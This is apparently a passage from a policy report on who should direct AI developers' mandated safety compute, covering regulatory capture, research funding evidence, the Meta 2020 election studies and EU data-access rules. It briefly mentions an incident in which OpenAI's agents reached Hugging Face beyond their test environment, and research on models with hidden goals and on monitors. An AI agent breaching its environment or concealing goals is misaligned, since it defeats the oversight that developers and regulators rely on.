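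ARPA-E's readiness to end projects is consistent with the evidence for tolerating failure if a funder can stop an experiment without punishing the person who ran it. A Howard Hughes scientist can abandon a bad idea in the second year and keep the appointment. A university scientist whose three-year grant pays for only one project may keep pursuing a bad idea. Under a safety share, a team whose method for detecting misaligned models kept failing could lose that project's 40 units but keep its salaries and 10 units to try something new.

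That would require a director who understood the work well enough to tell a project that will fail from one that is only starting slowly. ARPA-E depends on hiring such people for a few years at a time.

### Topic, time and failure

Most of these comparisons changed more than one thing at once, and only some of them tested who should set the topic.

| Evidence | Who set the topic | How long the money lasted | What happened after failure |
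|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | The scientists, in both groups | About five years, compared with three to five | A lenient first review, compared with difficulty renewing a grant |
| Ederer and Manso | The participants, in every group | 20 rounds for all | Early losses cost nothing in one group and reduced pay in another |
| Howell and colleagues | The company or the Air Force | Three months for open topics, nine for specified ones | Much the same for both |
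| Myers | The NIH or the scientists | Broadly similar | Broadly similar |
| Goldstein and Kearney | A manager set the goal and researchers proposed projects | Usually a few years, with quarterly checks | The manager could revise or end the project |

The evidence for long-term funding comes from studies in which people could already choose their own topics. The Air Force's open grants did well in only three months, so letting applicants choose the topic doesn't seem to require long-term funding, at least for early work by companies that already had something in development. A director could therefore name a broad problem and still give researchers several years to work on it.

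### Free choice inside a company

If a law lets a developer direct its safety share, managers may choose the topics instead of researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, depended on senior managers for its compute, so from the team's point of view its work was directed research, with the executives as the customer. The studies in favor of open topics therefore don't automatically support leaving the choice to developers. They could equally support a rule that protects a safety team's choices from its managers.

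Companies may have a reason to allow that freedom anyway, because scientists may accept lower pay in return. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern looked at biologists who had several job offers. Employers that let their scientists take part in open science, for instance by publishing, tended to offer the same person less money. The sample was small, and freedom to publish is not the same as freedom to choose a topic, but the finding is some evidence that z, the extra pay for accepting direction, exists. Safety researchers may be a partial exception, because many took the job to work on a particular danger and might be pleased if a regulator told their employer to fund that work.

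AI agents weaken this argument, since nobody has to pay an agent more to work on a dull topic. In the model, if z falls to zero, direction is better whenever the director is more likely than the researcher to find the useful approach. The only argument left for letting researchers choose is that they may know better which approach will be useful.

The study's measures of success are harder to apply to a safety share. The Air Force wanted technologies that would also sell to civilians, so Howell and colleagues counted venture capital and patents as successes. In a safety share, commercial value can be a warning sign, because a project that attracts investors may be one the company would have paid for anyway, or one that mainly makes models more capable.

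The open competitions also worked partly because companies knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force had never considered, and a small grant could lead to a much larger defense contract. A developer's own safety team has no such customer. Howell and colleagues suggest in *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, their summary for Microeconomic Insights, that openness may be best suited to modular technologies that newcomers can easily work on. A frontier model is expensive and closed, and outsiders can't take out a part and improve it. A monitor that reads a model's output is more modular, so open calls might do better for monitors than for research on how training produces hidden goals.

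The Howard Hughes scientists also had years to recover from a bad start, whereas the whole takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months. A safety share could support five-year appointments now, while there may still be time for them to produce results. Once a takeoff had begun, being able to stop a failing project within weeks would probably be more useful than having a patient funder.

As with the defense contracts, research funded under a safety share could be judged by whether anyone uses the result. If developers had to publish their safety research, an auditor could record which methods other developers had adopted after two years. Adoption would be an imperfect measure, because a company might prefer a cheap method to a good one, but it would reflect public benefit more closely than citation counts do.

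With that measure, a regulator could test topic choice by randomly assigning some projects to narrow calls and others to broad ones, but the test would need to be large. Suppose other developers adopted the results of 17 percent of projects from narrow calls and 28 percent from broad ones, a gap about as big as the effect of an open Air Force grant on defense contracts. With 20 projects of each kind, the standard error would be about 13 points, larger than the 11-point gap. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 200 projects of each kind. That total of 400 exceeds the roughly 300 projects of every type that OpenAI's research chief has had to rank, so several developers would have to take part.

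## How each arrangement can be captured

A director who understands the field and sets a sensibly broad agenda could still choose research that suits the developers. A body is captured when its decisions favor the industry it oversees or takes money from. This could happen under any of the four arrangements. The main danger in some is money, while in others it is dependence on the developer's information or agreement with its opinions.

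### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was trucking in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, states tended to allow heavier trucks where the railroads' average haul was longer and trucks threatened them less. Weight limits also tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks, so the railroads did not always get their way.

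People now identify Stigler's paper with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses and gives a famous sentence from it as the main example.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the research that followed, including work on revolving doors (the movement of staff between regulators and industry), lobbying with information, coercive pressure and influence over committees. His definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. This is so broad that it includes a developer correcting a factual mistake in a regulator's research plan.

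Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require much more than evidence that an industry benefited. In their definition, the industry must intend to turn regulation away from the public interest and must act on that intention. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

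Many well-known diagnoses fail this test. Writers often quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railroads' way. But the letter shows only what Olney expected the commission to do. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, describes a similar case from 1927, when federal regulators refused to open more frequencies to radio stations. Later writers blamed existing broadcasters, who gained from less competition. But two of the book's contributors found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

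Moss and Carpenter also separate weak capture, which reduces the benefit of a rule, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule. Suppose a safety share costs society 60 and would produce extra safety worth 100. If capture destroys 30 of that benefit, the share still yields a net benefit of 10. If capture destroys 50, the share produces a net loss of 10, and legislators should replace it or drop it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most capture is weak and that agencies can reduce it, so they object to treating every sign of capture as a reason to deregulate. They also concede that evidence is still scarce, so their view is a reasonable guess more than a finding.

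Their insistence on intent is a poor fit for cultural capture, which the legal scholar James Kwak describes in a chapter of the book. In cultural capture, regulators absorb an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe they are serving the public, which can happen without anyone planning it. For a safety share, the motive matters less than the result, because 250 units of compute spent on the wrong problems do equally little good whether or not anyone intended it.

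Suppose an official must decide whether to order a study of hidden goals in a developer's next model. The developer might pay part of her institute's budget and hint that it could stop. She might hope to work for the developer in two years at four times her salary. Her only information might be the developer's own account of how it trained the model. Or she might have studied with the developer's researchers, read the same papers, and sincerely agree with them that the study would waste compute. Payments and job offers leave records that a journalist can find. Dependence on the developer for information is harder to detect, and a shared outlook is harder still, because an official who had simply reached the right conclusion would look the same.

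In a model by De Chiara, an economist at the University of Barcelona, a rule that depends on what the official reported is usually a more efficient answer to the job offer than a blanket ban on working for developers afterward. For example, an official who had found a fault in an AI model could join its developer at once, while one who had cleared the model would have to wait. This rule could tempt ambitious officials to report faults that aren't there, but it would stop the developer from rewarding leniency with a job.

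### When the developer chooses

When a developer directs its own share, there is no separate body for the industry to capture. The developer's choices can still distort the published research that regulators and the public use to judge whether models are safe.

Medicine has the best measurements of this. The 2017 update of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

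| How often studies had | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

About 64 percent of sponsored studies would find that a product worked if half of the other studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

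The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Lundh and his colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomized patients or kept track of them, and sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. The review rated its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low, though its senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence "definitive" in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which could explain some of the gap. But the reviewers say a sponsor can also influence the outcome through how it frames questions and designs studies, and an ordinary quality check could miss both.

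*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design choice at the social media company Meta. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, but they used a stricter standard in studies of possible harm to the 2020 election. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) One election study found that people who left the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of things tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the result did not count as significant. The correction is good practice, but the result would have counted under the standard used for well-being.

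Developers can also bias a literature without producing any questionable studies. Suppose a model could misbehave in ten ways and a safeguard stops six of them. The developer pays for 20 studies on each of those six and one on each of the other four. Every study is correct and honestly reported. But 120 of the 124 find that the safeguard works, so a reader who counted papers would think it works in 97 percent of cases, when it stops only six of the ten kinds of misbehavior. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would not prevent this, because the developer would publish all 124.

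Some of the favored questions may be important. Coca-Cola has funded a great deal of research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial distraction, and the tobacco industry's research council is the most extreme known example. Technology companies have similarly favored research on how users spread misinformation over research on the design of their own platforms. An AI developer could do the same by spending most of its safety share on research into criminal misuse of its models. Misuse is a real danger, but the company would be more comfortable studying it than studying whether its own training methods produce models with hidden goals.

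A publication rule cannot reveal what an experiment would have found if nobody runs it. Four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

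A developer can also mislead people with research it didn't pay for. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which a propagandist passes only the convenient results of honest, independent studies to policy makers. This can work better than producing biased studies, especially when there are many scientists and each study is too small to be reliable. If a safeguard does nothing, but each small study has a 10 percent chance of making it look useful, a hundred studies would give the developer about ten to show to legislators. In the model, journalists who reported both sides equally did not help policy makers and sometimes slowed them down.

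The paper also describes industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose usual methods tend to favor it. The scientists don't have to change anything. This is the main risk in letting developers choose which nonprofits receive their donated compute.

### When a regulator chooses

A regulator that knows less than the industry may have to let the industry do part of its job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some employees of aircraft makers to approve work on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, much more power than it had first described to the FAA. Key officials certifying the plane did not know about the change. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings in two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2020, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee cited a 2016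 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized employees who replied had perceived undue pressure.

This may be dependence more than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, is a similar case. It became a standard example of a captured agency, but Christopher Carrigan, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, found that voters and legislators had also pushed it toward the industry and given it aims that could conflict. Replacing its inspectors would not have solved that. If Congress told an AI regulator to direct safety research and also to help American developers win, the regulator's agenda would probably tilt toward the developers even without lobbying.

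Some bias toward the industry may be worth accepting. Nolan McCarty, in another chapter, argues that in very complex fields a regulator may have to rely on the industry's information in ways that favor the industry, and that the public can still be better off than with a ban or no regulation. A regulator directing safety-share research could accept too much of the developers' advice and still direct some useful work. It would be more worrying if nobody on its staff could tell which parts of the advice were wrong.

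Government AI institutes have gained this expertise partly by hiring from developers. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI some years before he became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves is evidence of capture. An institute that refused to hire anyone with such a background would struggle to understand the models and would rely even more on what developers told it. Still, an official who expects to apply to Anthropic next year has a reason not to order research that Anthropic's managers would oppose.

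Outside assessors would face pressure too. The AI Futures Project expects developers to try to convince risk assessors that their models aren't dangerous, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a range of for-profit and nonprofit private auditors with deep access to developers' systems, to avoid relying on companies "grading their own homework" or on government having all the necessary expertise.

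*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a single central regulator. Government would instead authorize several private bodies to oversee developers, and a developer that submitted to one would be protected from lawsuits over what its users do. A developer would find it harder to capture all of these bodies, but it would have less need to, because it could pick the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. They would have to be strong if the same bodies also chose research, because a developer would prefer a body that chose to test its next product rather than study its training methods.

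Two of the protections that Moss and Carpenter list suit a research regulator particularly well. One is a "devil's advocate", a staff member whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. This could counter a shared outlook, at least if the agency sometimes changed its mind. The other is outside review of an agency's failures to act. If a regulator never ordered a study of hidden goals, there would be no decision to challenge, so the law could require it to explain each year which major risks it had left out of its agenda.

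### When a panel or public funder chooses

Two cases at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show that sponsors can influence a public funder despite peer review. In 2012 the National Football League promised $30 million for research, mostly on brain injuries, through a foundation that raises private money for the NIH. In 2015, after peer review, the NIH chose a $16 million project led by Robert Stern of Boston University to detect chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in living people. Stern had publicly criticized the league's proposed legal settlement with former players.

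In May 2016, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that the league had improperly tried to influence the NIH's choice. League representatives had objected to Stern and questioned the fairness of the review. One of those involved, a doctor who helped lead the league's committee on head injuries, belonged to a group that had applied for the same money. The league rejected the accusation and said it had raised its concerns through the proper channels.

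The NIH kept Stern's project and paid for it with public money. The league didn't change the reviewers' choice, but it avoided paying for it, and the partnership ended in 2017 with about half of the promised money unspent. The reviewers' decision survived because the NIH had another source of funds. A panel that depended entirely on the league would have had to choose between funding Stern's project and keeping its budget.

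In the second case, the funder's own staff sought the industry's help. The NIH's institute on alcohol abuse planned a $100 million trial in which about 7,800 people would have either one drink a day or none. Five alcohol companies agreed to pay about two-thirds of the cost through the same foundation. In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that officials and scientists had courted the industry years earlier and suggested that the trial might show benefits from moderate drinking.

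An internal NIH review then found that staff had favored the eventual lead scientist before the competition opened and had hidden their contacts with the industry from colleagues. It also found that the trial was too small and too short to detect some likely harms, such as extra cases of cancer. Francis Collins, the NIH director, stopped the trial in June 2018.

The league objected to a choice that reviewers had already made, and it did so in phone calls and emails that left a record. The alcohol companies had no need to object, because officials had settled the research question, and in effect the scientist, before any reviewer saw a proposal. An AI panel would be open to the same kind of influence if its staff discussed the wording of a call for proposals with developers before issuing it. Members could then choose fairly among 40 proposals on preventing misuse without knowing that an earlier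 draft of the call had also covered hidden goals in AI systems. Publishing every contact between staff and developers before a call opens would be an easy precaution.

Peer review also helps less if the whole profession leans one way. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) points out that the forces economists blame for the capture of regulators apply to economists too. He found that papers whose conclusions favored company managers were more likely to appear in economics journals and to attract citations, though some of those papers may simply have been better.

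*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) warns that industry incentives can affect which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants and tenure. A panel could therefore exclude everyone with a financial interest and still share most of the developers' assumptions. For instance, members who had spent their careers fixing faults in trained models might dismiss a proposal to avoid the usual training methods altogether. Appointing a few economists, security specialists or known critics would make such blind spots less likely, although these outsiders would have their own.

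### When a grantmaker chooses

Having many grantmakers protects against capture only if they are independent, and Coefficient Giving alone supplies more than half the money, on the bulletin's estimates. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. If Coefficient has 54 percent and ten others split the rest evenly, that number is about three. The unusual project with a one in five chance at each funder would then find support about 49 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if there were five equal-sized funders.

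A dominant funder can also change research without rejecting any proposals. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies with tobacco companies, points out that researchers are likely to change their questions once they know what a funder won't support. A young researcher who believed Coefficient disliked a topic might never propose it, and Coefficient wouldn't know it had discouraged her.

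The funders also have ties to a developer. People or organizations behind four of the field's funders invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Coefficient's donor Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the organization that later became Macroscopic Ventures.

Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed in its public explanation of the grant that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei were engaged and that her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy.

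The funders have answers. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that a close partnership, with a board seat for Karnofsky, would help it improve OpenAI's approach to safety. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not gain from it personally. Tallinn has praised Anthropic's focus on safety but has also said he isn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems.

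The funders' grants are better evidence than their statements. Tallinn's fund favors speed limits and off-switches that could reduce the value of his own shares, and Coefficient supports Redwood Research, a critic of developers. These grants count against the idea that funders are simply protecting their investments, though Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach embarrassed Anthropic's rival. They are weaker evidence against a shared outlook. Moving shares into a nonprofit removes the personal profit, but the nonprofit would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well, and friends and former colleagues would still tend to find each other's ideas reasonable.

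The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest financial conflict. For every $100 billion of OpenAI shares it owns, a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost it $1 billion, more than seven times the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalizing. Anyone can see this conflict from the foundation's name and discount its choices accordingly. But a law that sent developers' compute to outside funders should probably not let the foundation direct OpenAI's contribution.

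### The charge against the 2026 calls for regulation

Critics also suspect that the developers are shaping the rules. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, while Amodei published a call to slow frontier development. AI Central, a Substack newsletter, charged that these moves served the companies behind them. Audits, embedded evaluators and a legal duty of care all require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest developers can afford. The newsletter also complained that the proposed remedies ignored the engineering failures that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

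This fits Stigler's view that an industry with enough political power would usually ask for control over new entrants instead of cash, because it would have to share the cash with anyone who joined later. Rules can hold back new entrants even when they do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's examples, which include drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. Both sets of rules impose costs that established firms can handle far better than small ones.

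Amodei answered a similar charge in October 2025, after David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its heaviest duties. OpenAI had written in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without this kind of regulation.

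Thresholds largely answer the concern about small companies, but they help less with a well-funded challenger that has just reached the frontier. AI Central infers the companies' motives mainly from who would benefit, an inference Carpenter and Moss reject, and this weakens its argument. Testing standards and audits could cover the security of test environments. OpenAI had also opposed those California bills until that week, which would be odd if it wanted them as a barrier to rivals, unless it had changed its strategy. The political process doesn't always favor the largest firms, either. Stigler's own figures show that when the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent.

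A safety share should be a fairly weak barrier to entry because it grows with a company's compute, but the cost of proving compliance does not grow in the same way. If an audit costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2 percent of a $10 billion compute budget and 10 percent of a $200 million one, which is one reason to pay auditors from a common fund.

The AI Futures Project's other floor, a minimum share of compute for serving customers, would be a much bigger obstacle for challengers. If 70 percent of the compute in use had to serve customers, a challenger with 100 units of compute and only enough customers to use 10 could run about 14 units in total. An established developer with millions of users would hardly be affected. If incumbents lobbied for the customer floor and resisted the safety floor, that would be good evidence for the critics.

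Companies are more likely to try to weaken the share. Moss and Carpenter think that companies today more often try to loosen rules than to use them against rivals, and they call such loosening corrosive capture. In a safety share, it would probably occur in the definition of safety research. A developer that persuaded legislators to count routine monitoring and product testing as safety research could comply with a 25 percent floor while changing very little. That definition would limit whoever directed the research, since even an honest panel can't direct compute that the law lets the developer use for something else.

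### The likeliest route in each arrangement

The entries on visibility are judgments from the cases above, since nobody has measured how often each kind of capture goes unnoticed.

| Who directs | Likeliest route of capture | How visible it would be | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choosing questions whose answers suit its products | Barely visible, because every published study can be sound | Publishing the projects it rejected along with its results, and letting outsiders study the neglected questions |
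| Regulator | Dependence on the developer's information, made worse by hopes of a job there | Job moves are easy to see, but dependence may stay hidden until something fails | Technical staff with their own access to models, waiting periods for lenient officials, and yearly reasons for the risks it leaves out |
| Independent panel or public funder | Sponsors' influence on the question before reviewers see proposals, and a profession that shares the industry's outlook | Attacks on a chosen project leave a trail, but early contacts may emerge only through a leak or an inquiry | Money that sponsors can't withdraw, public records of contacts, and members from outside the field |
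| External grantmaker | A shared outlook among a few funders, some with shares in developers | Investments and grants are often public, but proposals that nobody dared to write are not | More funders with different sources of wealth, sale of shares in developers, and a bar on directing the compute of a company they own |

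## Dividing the decisions among several bodies

Different bodies can make the five decisions about the reserved resources. A developer may be the only organization that can run an experiment on its unreleased model, but someone else can order the experiment and publish the result. Dividing the decisions also makes capture harder, because a developer that had won over the people who choose projects would still have to win over different people to suppress a finding.

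A law could divide the decisions in several ways. A regulator could rule out some kinds of work and let the developer choose among the rest. Outsiders could set the questions while the developer's staff ran the experiments. Or the law could split the safety share into portions and give each to a different director.

### Ruling out some kinds of work

In the delegation model, the best rule forbade the projects closest to the developer's own product and let the developer choose among the rest. A real regulator would have to define that limit in writing, and a list of banned topics would be easy to get around. Take the developer that spends its 250 units on research into misuse of the coming model (100), monitors (70), tests before release (50) and repairs to training rewards (30). If the regulator banned the monitors and the tests, the developer could move those 120 units to research on misuse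 of the coming model, and its research would be as closely tied to its product as before.

A cap on a broad category might work better. The regulator could allow up to 100 units for work on a single model and require the other 150 to go to methods that researchers try on at least two models of different designs. An auditor could check this from the records of each experiment, without guessing why the developer chose it. The rule would need a definition of "different", or developers would test everything on two nearly identical versions of one model.

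The auditor would need the records of every job on the reserved compute. To avoid delays, the developer could start a project that might not qualify while waiting for a ruling. If the auditor ruled against the project, its units would not count toward the share and the developer would have to replace them, much as Brazil's electricity companies must replace spending that ANEEL rejects.

The AI Futures Project mentions a blunter option while discussing another of its proposals, to limit which models a company may use for AI research. Exempting safety research from that limit would be useful, but companies might abuse the exemption. So the law could set a minimum for transparent safety compute and ban safety research on all other compute. Companies could then not excuse capability work on the other compute by calling it safety research. But a developer that wanted to do extra safety research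 would have to publish that too, which might discourage the extra research.

### The Meta election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics set the questions for a series of studies during the 2020 US election, while its staff handled much of the data. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the experiments. A random 27 percent of about 35,000 users received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. Staying off longer had close to zero effect on political polarization. The Facebook sample was more than ten times as large as in any earlier experiment of this kind that the team knew of, and Meta could match participants to records of their activity on the platform.

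*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes how the project divided the work. Two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, picked the other 15 academics, and Meta had no veto over their choices.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Agenda | The academics, within a mandate to study the two platforms' impact on the 2020 election |
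| Projects | The academics, subject to Meta's legal, privacy and feasibility reviews |
| People and money | Meta, which paid for the studies and supplied its own researchers. The academics took no money from it |
| Stopping | Nobody, because the team registered a stopping rule in advance |
| Publication | The academics. Meta could only ask them to remove confidential or personal information |

The stopping rule would have ended any treatment that, for instance, reduced people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points. The team checked in late October 2020 and found effects well below the limits. A similar rule could govern risky AI experiments, since a team can decide beforehand what model behavior would end the test.

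The academics also had the final say on the analysis plan, which set the strict statistical standard that Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrasted with Meta's looser one for benefits to users. The contrast is weaker evidence of Meta's influence if the academics had the final say on the stricter standard.

The academics had much less control over the data. Meta could have given them the raw records if they had become temporary employees, but they refused because they wanted no financial tie to the company. So Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned raw records into usable tables. The academics reviewed the code, looked at results over shared screens and, when possible, repeated the analysis on data without identifying details. Meta also refused to release the number of minutes people spent on its platforms, which it considered sensitive business information, so the advertising study had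 to report use relative to the average.

### Independence by permission

The project appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who belonged to neither team. He attended about 350 online meetings and did 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about what he saw.

Wagner thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not want future projects to copy it. The academics controlled the design and conclusions because Meta had agreed to let them, and Meta could still refuse at several points. For example, some academics wanted to invent new platform features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta allowed only simpler changes, such as showing posts in reverse chronological order.

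The academics also didn't know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The academics on one paper had asked for data on who follows whom, and understood that they could not have it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

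Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. These experiments were also the easiest to analyze, which was a legitimate reason to do them first. But the first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, issued a statement that Wagner thought claimed more than the papers showed, though the academics stopped Meta from releasing it before the papers came out.

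Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's commentary in *Science*, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, concluded that independence by permission "is not independent at all". That seems too harsh, because Meta could not block a result it disliked. But the academics could study only what Meta was willing to make possible.

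*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that five social scientists later wrote to *Science* about one of the studies, which had estimated how the news feed algorithm affected exposure to misinformation. They said the study had not accounted for temporary emergency changes that Meta made to the algorithm after the election. An AI developer could likewise update a model or its safeguards during an experiment, so outsiders would need a dated log of every change.

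A safety share would secure the resources for such a project, but it would not make the developer's staff more forthcoming. Suppose a panel asks whether a model hides its goals, and the staff test the model's answers as requested. An employee may know that an old training log would settle the question much faster, without mentioning it. Wagner wanted legal protection for company researchers who share such information. A law could also require developers to list the records and experiments they can provide, and give an observer like Wagner the right to attend meetings.

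### A right to data under Article 40

The European Union has turned permission of this kind into a legal right, at least for data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers used to depend on the companies' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Now they can apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for internal data on risks to society, such as threats to elections or to children's mental health. If the coordinator approves the researchers and their project, it sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets, but the coordinator decides whether to grant them.

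The researchers choose the question, the regulator decides whether they may pursue it, and the company must supply the data. To help researchers know what to ask for, the EU also requires companies to publish catalogs of their internal data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. But the companies still produce the data, so a European Commission official advised researchers to check it against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents.

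So far the right has been slow to produce research. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them. The meeting was meant to help launch the first data requests, so apparently none had yet reached a company. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) offered advice to other applicants after a coordinator turned down their request. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute points out that much of the work falls on the Irish regulator, because most of the companies have their European base in Ireland. A single agency that had to approve every outside question under a safety share could become a similar bottleneck.

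The right has some enforcement behind it. The Commission has already fined X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. It has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so Article 40 will also apply to OpenAI. Net.hr's *Komisija ChatGPT-ju, Redditu i Robloxu odredila status* puts the deadline for the extra duties at the end of December 2026, while Legit.ng's *EU Officially Designates ChatGPT, Two Others, Sets Date and Gives 9 Conditions* puts it a month later.

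Researchers could then request data about how ChatGPT affects its European users. They still could not make OpenAI retrain a model or test one it hasn't released. A safety share would need to add a right to have an experiment run and a deadline for approving it. Seven months of vetting would use up more than a third of the takeoff in Gan's model.

### What auditors can settle

All of these arrangements depend on someone checking what the developer did, but some checks require much more access than others. An auditor could confirm from compute records alone that 250 units went to the reserved projects. The auditor would need the proposals and the code to decide whether those projects were safety research. To estimate capability spillover, the auditor would also need to understand how the developer trains its frontier models.

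The AI Futures Project's alternative to publication, a safety floor that auditors adjust for spillover, depends on that last judgment. The group gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the adjustment could work. With 250 units for safety and 50 for capabilities, the group's assumed spillover adds the equivalent of another 50 capability units, or 20 percent of the safety compute. The company's effective capability budget is therefore 100. To hold it there while safety and capabilities share 300 units, the regulator would set the floor at

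s = 200 / (1 − r),

where r is the spillover rate. At 20 percent, the floor is 250. If the auditors find a rate of 30 percent, it rises to 286 and leaves 14 units for direct capability work. If they find 10 percent, it falls to 222 and leaves 78. The company's effective budget is 100 in every case, so it gains nothing by picking projects for their spillover. Above a rate of one-third, even a company with no direct capability work would exceed the target.

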